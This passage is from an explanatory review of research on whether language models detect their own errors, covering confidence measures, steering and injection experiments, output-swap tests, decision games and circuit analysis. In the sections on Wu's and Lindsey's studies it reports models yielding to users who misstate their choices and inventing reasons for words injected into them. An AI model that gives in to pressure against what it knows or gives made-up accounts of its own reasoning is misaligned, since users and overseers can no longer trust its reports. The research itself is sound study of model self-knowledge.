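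This can happen only if the same error affects both the rating and the decision. Errors probably do affect both to some extent, because both prompts show the model the same question and answer and ask it to judge the answer. For instance, a model that overrates answers containing a familiar name would rate them highly and also choose to give them. The test therefore rules out errors that affect only the rating, but not an inaccurate estimate that the model both reports and acts on.

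Kumaran also emphasizes that in several cases the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, which should not happen if it contained additional evidence about the truth. But coarse ratings can produce this result. When many answers share one rating, subtracting a multiple of answer probability ranks them in reverse order of answer probability. Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 to more than 98% of the harder questions, and its residual had an AUROC for correctness of 0.215. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.79, so exactly reversing its ranking would give 0.21. This distortion may also hide information about correctness in the other residuals. It makes the residual worse at predicting abstention, so it cannot explain why the residual still predicted it.

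### What steering adds

Kumaran's last experiment tested whether the part of stated confidence separate from answer probability can change Gemma 4's decisions. He computed one direction in the model's internal state from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low answer probability. He then removed from the first whatever it shared with the second, and added the rest to the internal state just before the model decided whether to abstain.

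Pushing Gemma 4's internal state towards low confidence raised the abstention rate more than pushing it towards high confidence lowered it, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Pushing along the direction specific to answer probability also changed the rate, so the decision to abstain is sensitive to both directions. The push was about 12% of the size of the internal state, large enough that an equal push in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

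The experiment suggests that the internal state behind a model's stated confidence affects whether the model abstains, but it doesn't show what that state represents. The state could be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a separate estimate of whether the answer is correct, because raising or lowering either one would change the model's decisions.

Varying the penalty for wrong answers could help show whether a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer or its estimate that the answer is correct. If a prompt warned of a heavy penalty before asking for confidence, readiness to commit should fall, while the estimate of correctness should stay the same.

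### Separate from answer probability, but less accurate

These results seem to conflict with the finding that stated confidence draws on a richer evaluation of the answer than its probability alone. The same four-phase multiple-choice experiment also supports that finding. Gemma 3's internal state just before it answered predicted both its verbal confidence and its answer probability, and much of what the state predicted about each could not be predicted from the other. But the state separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

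Confidence based on separate information can be a worse guide to whether a choice was right than the information behind the choice. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, confidence comes from a second impression with its own noise. Suppose the impression behind the choice has unit noise, so that 84% of choices are right. Confidence read from that same impression separates right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.80. If confidence instead comes from an independent second impression, the AUROC is 0.92 when that impression has equal noise and 0.68 when it has three times the noise.

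So the second-order reading of the internal evidence and Kumaran's result can both be right. A separate second signal gives a model the chance to notice an error that the original signal missed, but how often the model succeeds depends on the quality of the second signal. That quality was low on these multiple-choice questions. When Kumaran used all the confidence measures together to predict correctness, the unique contribution of the verbal measures was typically only about 2% of the explained variation.

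How well stated confidence predicts correctness also depends on the type of question. On open trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted correctness almost as well as answer probability did. In the multiple-choice version, each question had three wrong options written by a language model, only one of which was similar to the right answer. The models chose that option in 76% to 84% of their errors. It would be hard to reject by judging whether it looks plausible.

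### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's ordinary confidence predicts correctness poorly, training the model on its own record of successes and failures might help. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models in this way on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, so they had no finished answer to evaluate. The researchers read these predictions from a probe trained together with the model and tested them on topics left out of the training.

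Before training, the models' verbal estimates had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second comes from a probe rather than the models' words, but every model improved.

Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the models had learned. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct option, and compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a single option. With $M$ options,

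$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. Accuracy and consistency are both high when a model reliably picks the right answer, but only consistency is high when it reliably picks a wrong one. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

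On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test covered easy multiplication, and the training had included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test was much closer to the training data than a new medical speciality is.

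The same split appeared when Yax and colleagues tested every model on every subject. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked their consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and learned their accuracy on particular kinds of question only later.

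The probe's ability to track consistency does not seem to depend on reading the final layer, where the network prepares its output probabilities. When the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network instead, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy on arithmetic.

The training therefore seems to have taught the models to judge how strongly they favored an answer and to recognize which kinds of question they tend to get right. The first skill works on any subject but cannot reveal a mistake made with confidence. An outside observer with the same records could also learn the second. Neither is error monitoring in the sense of detecting a particular mistake. Because the models made their predictions before answering, the experiment doesn't show whether training on completed answers would work better.

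Yax and colleagues suggest that what Kumaran calls commitment may be similar to consistency. The two are probably different, because stated confidence correlated only weakly with answer probability in Kumaran's data (0.17 to 0.39) and still predicted abstention after he removed the overlap between those two measures. A model's untrained reports and its trained predictions can both miss firmly held errors, though for different reasons.

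### Relying on stated confidence

A high stated confidence is fairly good evidence that the model will go ahead with its answer, which helps predict when an automated system will stop and ask for help. Someone deciding whether to believe the answer needs separate evidence that the ratings track correctness. The best way to get it is to collect the model's ratings on questions of the same kind with known answers, then check calibration and AUROC.

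A model's average confidence error across mixed questions is a poor guide to its error at a given difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but the error depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a specified margin. When the margin was one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, although the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions, they tended to be underconfident.

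We would expect this pattern if confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Subtracting nine points from every rating would correct the average, but confidence would still be too high on hard questions and even further too low on easy ones. In the age task, average confidence was much closer to average score for reasoning models (53.5% and 54.2%) than for ordinary chat models (66.5% and 52.8%).

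When a model gives short answers without reasoning and its probabilities are available, answer probability is usually a better measure than stated confidence, once someone has calibrated it on similar questions. Reasoning models have no such clear alternative to stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard open questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 and its answer probability with an AUROC of 0.55, so neither would catch many of its errors.

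Training a model's confidence on questions with known answers can help, but results from Yax and colleagues suggest testing it again whenever the subject changes. One model's confidence matched its accuracy on arithmetic, but on medical questions it went back to reflecting how settled the model was on its answer. The model's arithmetic scores would not have revealed this problem.

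## Tests that separate error monitoring from its imitation

A model can report low confidence in its wrong answers without monitoring its errors. If it has learned that questions about rare diseases are hard, it will report low confidence in its answers to them, and many of those answers will be wrong. Someone could give the same confidence ratings after reading the questions without seeing the answers. A test of error monitoring has to rule out this explanation and several others.

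### A working criterion

A model monitors its own errors if an internal state carries information about an error beyond what the text shows, that state causes the model to report the error or revise its answer, and this effect persists when the wording or task changes.

A transformer computes all its states from the text and its parameters, so "beyond what the text shows" has to mean beyond what others could conclude from the same text. Let $E$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $S$ be the model's internal state, and let $O$ be the best estimate that outside models with similar knowledge can make from the question and answer. The state carries extra information if

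$$P(E=1\mid S,O)\neq P(E=1\mid O)$$

This requirement excludes doubt that comes from a difficult topic or an oddly worded answer. It also excludes proofreading, in which a model checks a finished answer against what it knows, just as an equally well-informed stranger would. Proofreading is useful and isn't surface imitation, but it gives the model no special insight into its own mistakes.

Requiring the state to cause the report rules out information that the network holds but does not use. For instance, a probe of Qwen 2.5 3B predicted wrong solutions very well, but steering along the probe's direction hardly improved them. Requiring the link between state and report to hold across different wordings and tasks rules out habits tied to one kind of prompt, such as apologising whenever a user asks "Are you sure?".

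Lindsey (2026) sets similar conditions for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model's description of its state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not be something the model could infer by reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state internally before describing it. A model that says "love" when asked what it is thinking about, only because someone stimulated it to say that word, doesn't meet this last condition. Error monitoring requires less in one respect, because a model can demonstrate it by revising its output without describing the error.

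The patching results in Gemma 3 27B are good evidence that an internal state influences the model's judgments of its own answers. They don't show whether that state contains any information that an outside model could not work out.

### Knowing one's own errors or knowing what is hard

The direct test is to compare a model with outsiders. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, whether they could answer questions on general facts, law, mathematics, scientific programming and other subjects. The researchers then compared pairs of models on the questions where one said yes and the other said no. If the models know their own abilities, the one that said yes should tend to do better on those questions. If both react to the same signs of difficulty and one is simply bolder, their disagreement should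 not predict which of them is right.

Moran and Whiting measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.037 on general facts, 0.025 on competition mathematics and 0.072 on a more standard mathematics set. Even these small values need a control for overall ability. Suppose one model can't answer any of the questions and always reports zero confidence. The differences between the two models then depend only on the other model's confidence and performance, and that model can score well by recognising questions that are hard for everyone. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every set except the standard mathematics one.

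The exception arose because reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it, which gave them an advantage over models that didn't. There was no reliable relationship among pairs of reasoning models or among pairs of models without reasoning training.

For each question set, Moran and Whiting also asked one representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times. On general facts, how often Claude 3 Haiku said yes predicted which of its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.62. Averaging the judgements of all the models gave 0.75. Averaging across models removes more noise than asking one model repeatedly, so the comparison favours the group. But the result fits the main finding that a model's estimate of difficulty applies to other models about as well as to itself.

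The title claims more than the study tested. Most of the questions came before the model had answered. The others asked whether a model that had answered correctly could have done so without some extra information. Neither kind of question required a model to find an error in a finished answer, and the human evidence suggests that confidence judgments improve after people act. Single yes-or-no replies also hide finer differences in confidence. The results are good evidence against self-specific knowledge in advance, but they provide little evidence about error monitoring afterwards.

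*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, November 2026) suggests that the timing matters. Kim and Moon tested 33 models that accept images as well as text. Before answering any test questions, each model predicted its accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. To isolate self-knowledge, Kim and Moon calculated how far each model's accuracy was above or below what the other models' average would suggest. They did the same for its predictions, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation is zero if a model knows only what is hard for every model.

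The measure averaged 0.12 for the open models' stated predictions, with a confidence interval that included zero. It averaged 0.26 for the probabilities the models gave their own answers, even with only five questions of each kind and no marking. Other models' answer probabilities did not reveal the same weaknesses, so the models produce some self-specific information once they start answering. Yet the confidence they stated in words after each answer contained little of this information. The result concerns kinds of task rather than single mistakes, but it shows how a model can have the information the criterion requires without its reports depending on it.

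Choosing the outside model is difficult. A much stronger observer will find more errors because it has more knowledge, and a weaker one will make almost any model look self-aware. Lindsey describes work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict the behaviour of similar models better than that of dissimilar ones, but predict their own behaviour no better than that of similar models. The fairest observer is therefore a closely similar model, such as a version from a slightly different training run.

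### Changing the internal state while the text stays the same

If a researcher changes a model's internal state but not the text, a system that relies only on cues in the text should give the same report as before.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried this with questions that came with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. They call the internal representation of each possible answer a "belief", whether or not the model treats it as true. To measure a belief's strength, they copied internal states from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt that asks for a description, and counted how often the answer appeared in the resulting text.

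They then gave Gemma 3 27B 30 example questions, each labeled 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of Gemma's belief in either the false answer or the true one, and had it label new questions. In the prompt, they called the label a "brain activation" score and did not explain what it measured. Gemma chose the right label 42% of the time for the false answer and 48% for the true one, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions where Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B held beliefs of different strength, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's.

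When the researchers injected a state representing the false answer into the question, Gemma rated the strength of that belief as "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. Its "high" ratings for the true answer fell from 35% to 23%. Injecting an unrelated belief changed little, so the model wasn't just reacting to any disturbance.

This is fairly convincing evidence that the ratings depend on the internal state, but weaker evidence of monitoring. Adding a representation of New York may have much the same effect as mentioning New York a few more times. The model could then pick the label that went with such prompts in the examples, without representing the fact that it holds a belief. The researchers say that confirming a separate second-order process would require an analysis of the mechanism. A control could add mentions of New York to the text until the internal state shifted by the same amount,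 then compare the ratings. Also, the model rated how strong an answer was, not whether it was wrong. A test of error monitoring would need labels that mark the model's answers as right or wrong.

Lindsey came closer to testing error detection by asking Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replacing its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. By itself this proves little, because any reader can see that "bread" is unrelated to the sentence.

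In the main condition, the experimenter also added a representation of "bread" to the model's internal state while it processed the sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. A judgment based only on the text should not have changed.

Lindsey's study has good controls, tested on 50 sentence-word pairs. Injecting the matching word had a larger effect than injecting an unrelated one. Injecting the word after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models tested.

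The result suggests that the model compares the word in its reply with the one it was about to produce. This resembles the proposal that human error neurons compare a copy of the motor command with the expected action. This kind of check can catch a slip, where the output differs from the plan, but not a confident mistake, because a wrong answer that the model planned to give matches the plan. Under greedy decoding, such slips would come almost entirely from outside interference.

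Another possible explanation is that adding "bread" to the model's representation of the sentence makes the word fit that representation. The model would then be evaluating the fit afresh, without using a plan. The copying test shows that the model could still retrieve the sentence's words, but not that their meaning was unaffected. A more precise experiment would alter only the part of the model's state that predicts the next word.

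*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) adds that models can report when someone else has written part of their reply, but seem to determine this only when a question requires it. A model's predictions also change when it reads its own text, but this implicit recognition depends on a different mechanism, so a change in predictions cannot substitute for a report.

### Changing the output

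The opposite approach changes the answer and leaves the states before it alone. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. A system that monitors its output should detect that it did not choose the word. One that only continues the text should treat the word as a typo or try to make sense of it.

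Every model became less certain of what to write next after a swap. Cetoli measured this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of each token's probability. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer. At the upper end, in gpt-oss-20b, a typical token after a swap was only 58% as probable as in a normal answer. Yet the models reported that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. The share of replies that commented on the odd word at all ranged from 1% to 46%. One reply from Gemma 3 27B, for example, attributed "scarf" to an attempt to be playful. The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most often.

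Neither measure is strong evidence about monitoring, despite the striking gap between them. Strange text makes the next word harder for any reader to predict, so the rise in surprisal needs to be compared with the rise in a second model that reads the same altered answer. The 0.1% rate also comes from a harsh test, because the models had no reason to suspect interference and could sensibly explain a stray word as a typo.

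The design also prevented some correct reports. The software kept replacing "the", so it would have altered the explanation of any model that tried to name the missing word. Qwen2.5-32B ended up writing that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". One of the few replies that counted as aware of the switch only proposed changing "hammock" to "Sunday" in a list of weekdays. A better version would swap one word, make no further changes, and then ask the model about its answer. It would also need trials without a swap, since Cetoli notes that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they have detected something.

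Researchers can also misdescribe a choice after the model has made it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness procedure to a common AI training task, in which people pick the better of two chatbot replies. On some trials, Wu then showed the 50 participants the reply they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. They reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. But some explanations for unreported swaps still described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Failing to report a swap therefore does not prove that a person registered nothing.

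Wu gave 15 language models the same kind of choice. After a model had picked reply B and explained why, the user calmly said that the model had preferred A and asked for its reasons. A control condition used the same words with the correct letter. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When its first answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that detection depended on matching text, not on self-monitoring.

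That seems right for DeepSeek-R1, but the increase was reliable in only four of the 15 models, and six detected nearly every false claim either way. More basically, the original choice was still in the conversation, so a model could detect the false claim by rereading that choice, without any self-monitoring. Some models that accepted the claim may also have known it was false and complied anyway, since models typically gave in more than 90% of the time when the user named the right choice but pressed them to change it.

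Editing the transcript to agree with the false claim would remove the easy clue. But any such test is limited in what it can find, because a transformer's later states are the same, apart from rounding errors, whether the model writes "B" or an experimenter types it in the same place. The model can only compare the word with what it had computed up to that point. Lindsey's experiment examined this comparison.

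### Decisions in place of self-reports

A model may have been trained on thousands of human descriptions of doubt, so its self-reports are poor evidence of self-knowledge. Animal researchers can't ask for reports, so they rely on their subjects' decisions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted their methods into two games for LLMs.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible between them. A model that detects its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong, while one that imitates caution should pass those that look hard. To tell these apart, Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length and answer type, and where possible for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people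 would know the answer.

With these controls, delegation correlated with whether the model had answered wrongly in an earlier test, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Delegation correlated more strongly with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both of its members, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

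One possible shortcut is that "delegate" wins by default when every answer has a low probability, since the options compete for the same probability. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they output only the decision whether to delegate. But the controls don't include how often other models miss each question, so the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found could explain part of the result. The model also decides before it answers, as in Moran and Whiting's experiment.

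The Second Chance Game tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to anticipate what it would have said and avoid it. Rewording a prompt can change an answer by accident, so Ackerman also told the model in a neutral condition that its answer had been lost. The score compares the two rates of change:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{change rate in the game}-\text{change rate in the neutral condition}}{1-\text{change rate in the neutral condition}}$$

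If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral condition and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.5. The best models had a lift of about 0.5. Ackerman checked whether they were guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both multiple-choice sets, a lift that none of these strategies could explain.

Even their success has a simple explanation. A model can choose the option it now rates second highest without representing that it chose the top one before. Because models learn of the error from the prompt, the game tests whether they can predict their own answers, not whether they can find their own mistakes.

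Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested decisions after an answer. Twenty models completed 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. The main score is

$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

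Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all its scored answers were right. Eight models had an average Δ of at least 15 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4. The most accurate models were often not the most selective.

The ranking depends on very few errors. In one area, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 97.7% of 88 items right, which leaves two wrong answers. Its Δ there was 93.0 points, which is what it would get by withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its Δ there would have been 43, and its average would have dropped to 29.4, or fourth place, assuming all five areas count equally. The three-way grouping is also fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies about half the models.

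A model can also get a high Δ without checking its answers. Suppose half of 100 questions look hard, and a model gets 30 of those 50 wrong but only 10 of the others. If it withdraws every answer to a hard-looking question, it withdraws 30 of its 40 errors and 20 of its 60 right answers. Its Δ is 42 points, higher than any model's in the study. Δ can count as evidence of monitoring only if it compares right and wrong answers to equally hard questions.

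### Inspecting the circuit

A model can score well on an error-detection test by using a shallow method, and researchers can sometimes discover this by tracing the computation. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge whether short worked solutions were valid. A faulty solution might say that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The best model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was right on about 99% of pairs of faulty and correct solutions.

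The researchers looked for the connections in the network that drove these verdicts. Some of the most important involved attention heads, which move information between tokens. These heads became active when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer. This suggested a test. A model that checks the arithmetic should reject a solution that says 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, but one that only compares digits should accept it.

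All four models did very poorly on such solutions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from about 60% on the original pairs to 12%. To confirm the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the activity of six of the matching heads with their activity on a solution where the digits disagreed. The model then detected many more of the errors. Replacing six other heads, as a control, did not have this effect.

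All four models gave the right result every time they had to complete the sum. But they worked it out in their higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so the comparison could not use the result. Copying the state from layer 22 back into layer 1 at a neighbouring token raised error detection in Qwen2.5-1.5B by about 81 percentage points.

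An internal signal causes these models' verdicts, but it contains only what anyone could see by comparing two numbers on the page, so it would fail the criterion however well the models scored. The finding may not extend to current large models, since the study covers models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, single-digit addition and solutions written from templates. The method for finding the connections is also an approximation that can miss parts of a circuit. However, researchers could run the test with two matching errors on any model, because it needs no access to the model's internals.

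### An experiment that combines the tests

Each of these tests leaves open an explanation that another could rule out, so it makes sense to combine them. A combined test could use a model M and two outside models, N and P, that are closely related to M and about as accurate. The tasks would depend on different abilities, such as recalling facts, doing arithmetic and fixing code.

M would judge its own most probable answers, answers from N, and swapped answers, in which the researchers have replaced M's first choice with another of M's candidates. Half the answers in each of these three groups would be right. The researchers would match right and wrong answers, and the three groups, for how many other models get the question right and for the probability M gives to the answer. They would have to match across questions, because M's first choice is always more probable than its second on the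 same question.

Matching for probability matters because a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and each other's answers. Every model's predictions were least spread out when it read its own text. The effect was nearly absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and clear in those with around 70 billion. Without matching, M could treat N's answers differently just because their style was unfamiliar.

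M, N and P then each see the question and answer in a new prompt, rate the chance that the answer is wrong, and may replace it. The researchers vary the wording and place the answer in the model's turn half the time and in the user's turn the other half, since a model tends to trust an answer in its own turn. For M's own answers, they fit the equation

$$\log\frac{P(E=1)}{P(E=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1D+\beta_2A+\beta_3O_N+\beta_4R_M$$

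where $D$ is the question's difficulty, $A$ is M's average log-probability for the answer, $O_N$ is N's rating and $R_M$ is M's rating. If $\beta_4$ is zero, M's rating adds nothing to what the other measures reveal.

Any second rating helps to cancel out noise, so a value above zero is not enough to show error monitoring. For example, averaging the ratings of two equally good judges with independent noise raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84. The researchers should therefore fit the equation again with P's rating in place of M's. M has information about its own errors that an outsider lacks only if M's rating adds more than P's. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the uncertainty in an AUROC near 0.7 is about ±0.02, so detecting a small advantage would take a large experiment.

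The last step is to change M's internal state at the post-answer token. The researchers find the direction that separates right from wrong answers in the factual task, after removing what difficulty and answer probability explain. They add or subtract this direction during the arithmetic and code tasks, with random directions of the same size as a control. In a separate condition, they insert a representation of a swapped answer before that answer appears, as in Lindsey's experiment.

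| Explanation | M's own answers | Swapped answers | M's rating compared with P's | Changing M's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface imitation | Right and wrong rated alike after matching | Rejected only if they look odd | Adds no more | The error direction has no special effect |
| Readout of answer probability | Right and wrong rated alike after matching | Rated like own answers of equal probability | Adds no more | The error direction has no special effect |
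| Comparison with the plan | Right and wrong both accepted | Right and wrong both rejected | Adds no more | Inserting the swapped answer beforehand makes M accept it |
| Proofreading | Wrong ones rated lower | Wrong ones rated lower | Adds no more | The error direction changes ratings and revisions |
| Error monitoring | Wrong ones rated lower | Depends on whether the signal covers answers M did not choose | Adds more | The error direction changes ratings and revisions in all tasks |

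A model could well use different methods for different tasks. It might compare short answers with its plan, proofread code, and rely on answer probability for obscure facts. Researchers should therefore report results for each task separately before testing whether the same internal direction works in all of them.

People would fail parts of this experiment. Wu's participants overlooked most swaps, and the skilled typists accepted errors that experimenters had inserted. Someone who sincerely believes a false fact would rate that answer as highly as a true one. People catch their errors best when they know the right answer but press the wrong key, so the experiment should include easy questions on which M's software occasionally picks an improbable token. A group of people should do the same tasks, without the changes to internal states, so that a model that misses a swap or defends a false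 belief is judged against human performance rather than perfect performance.
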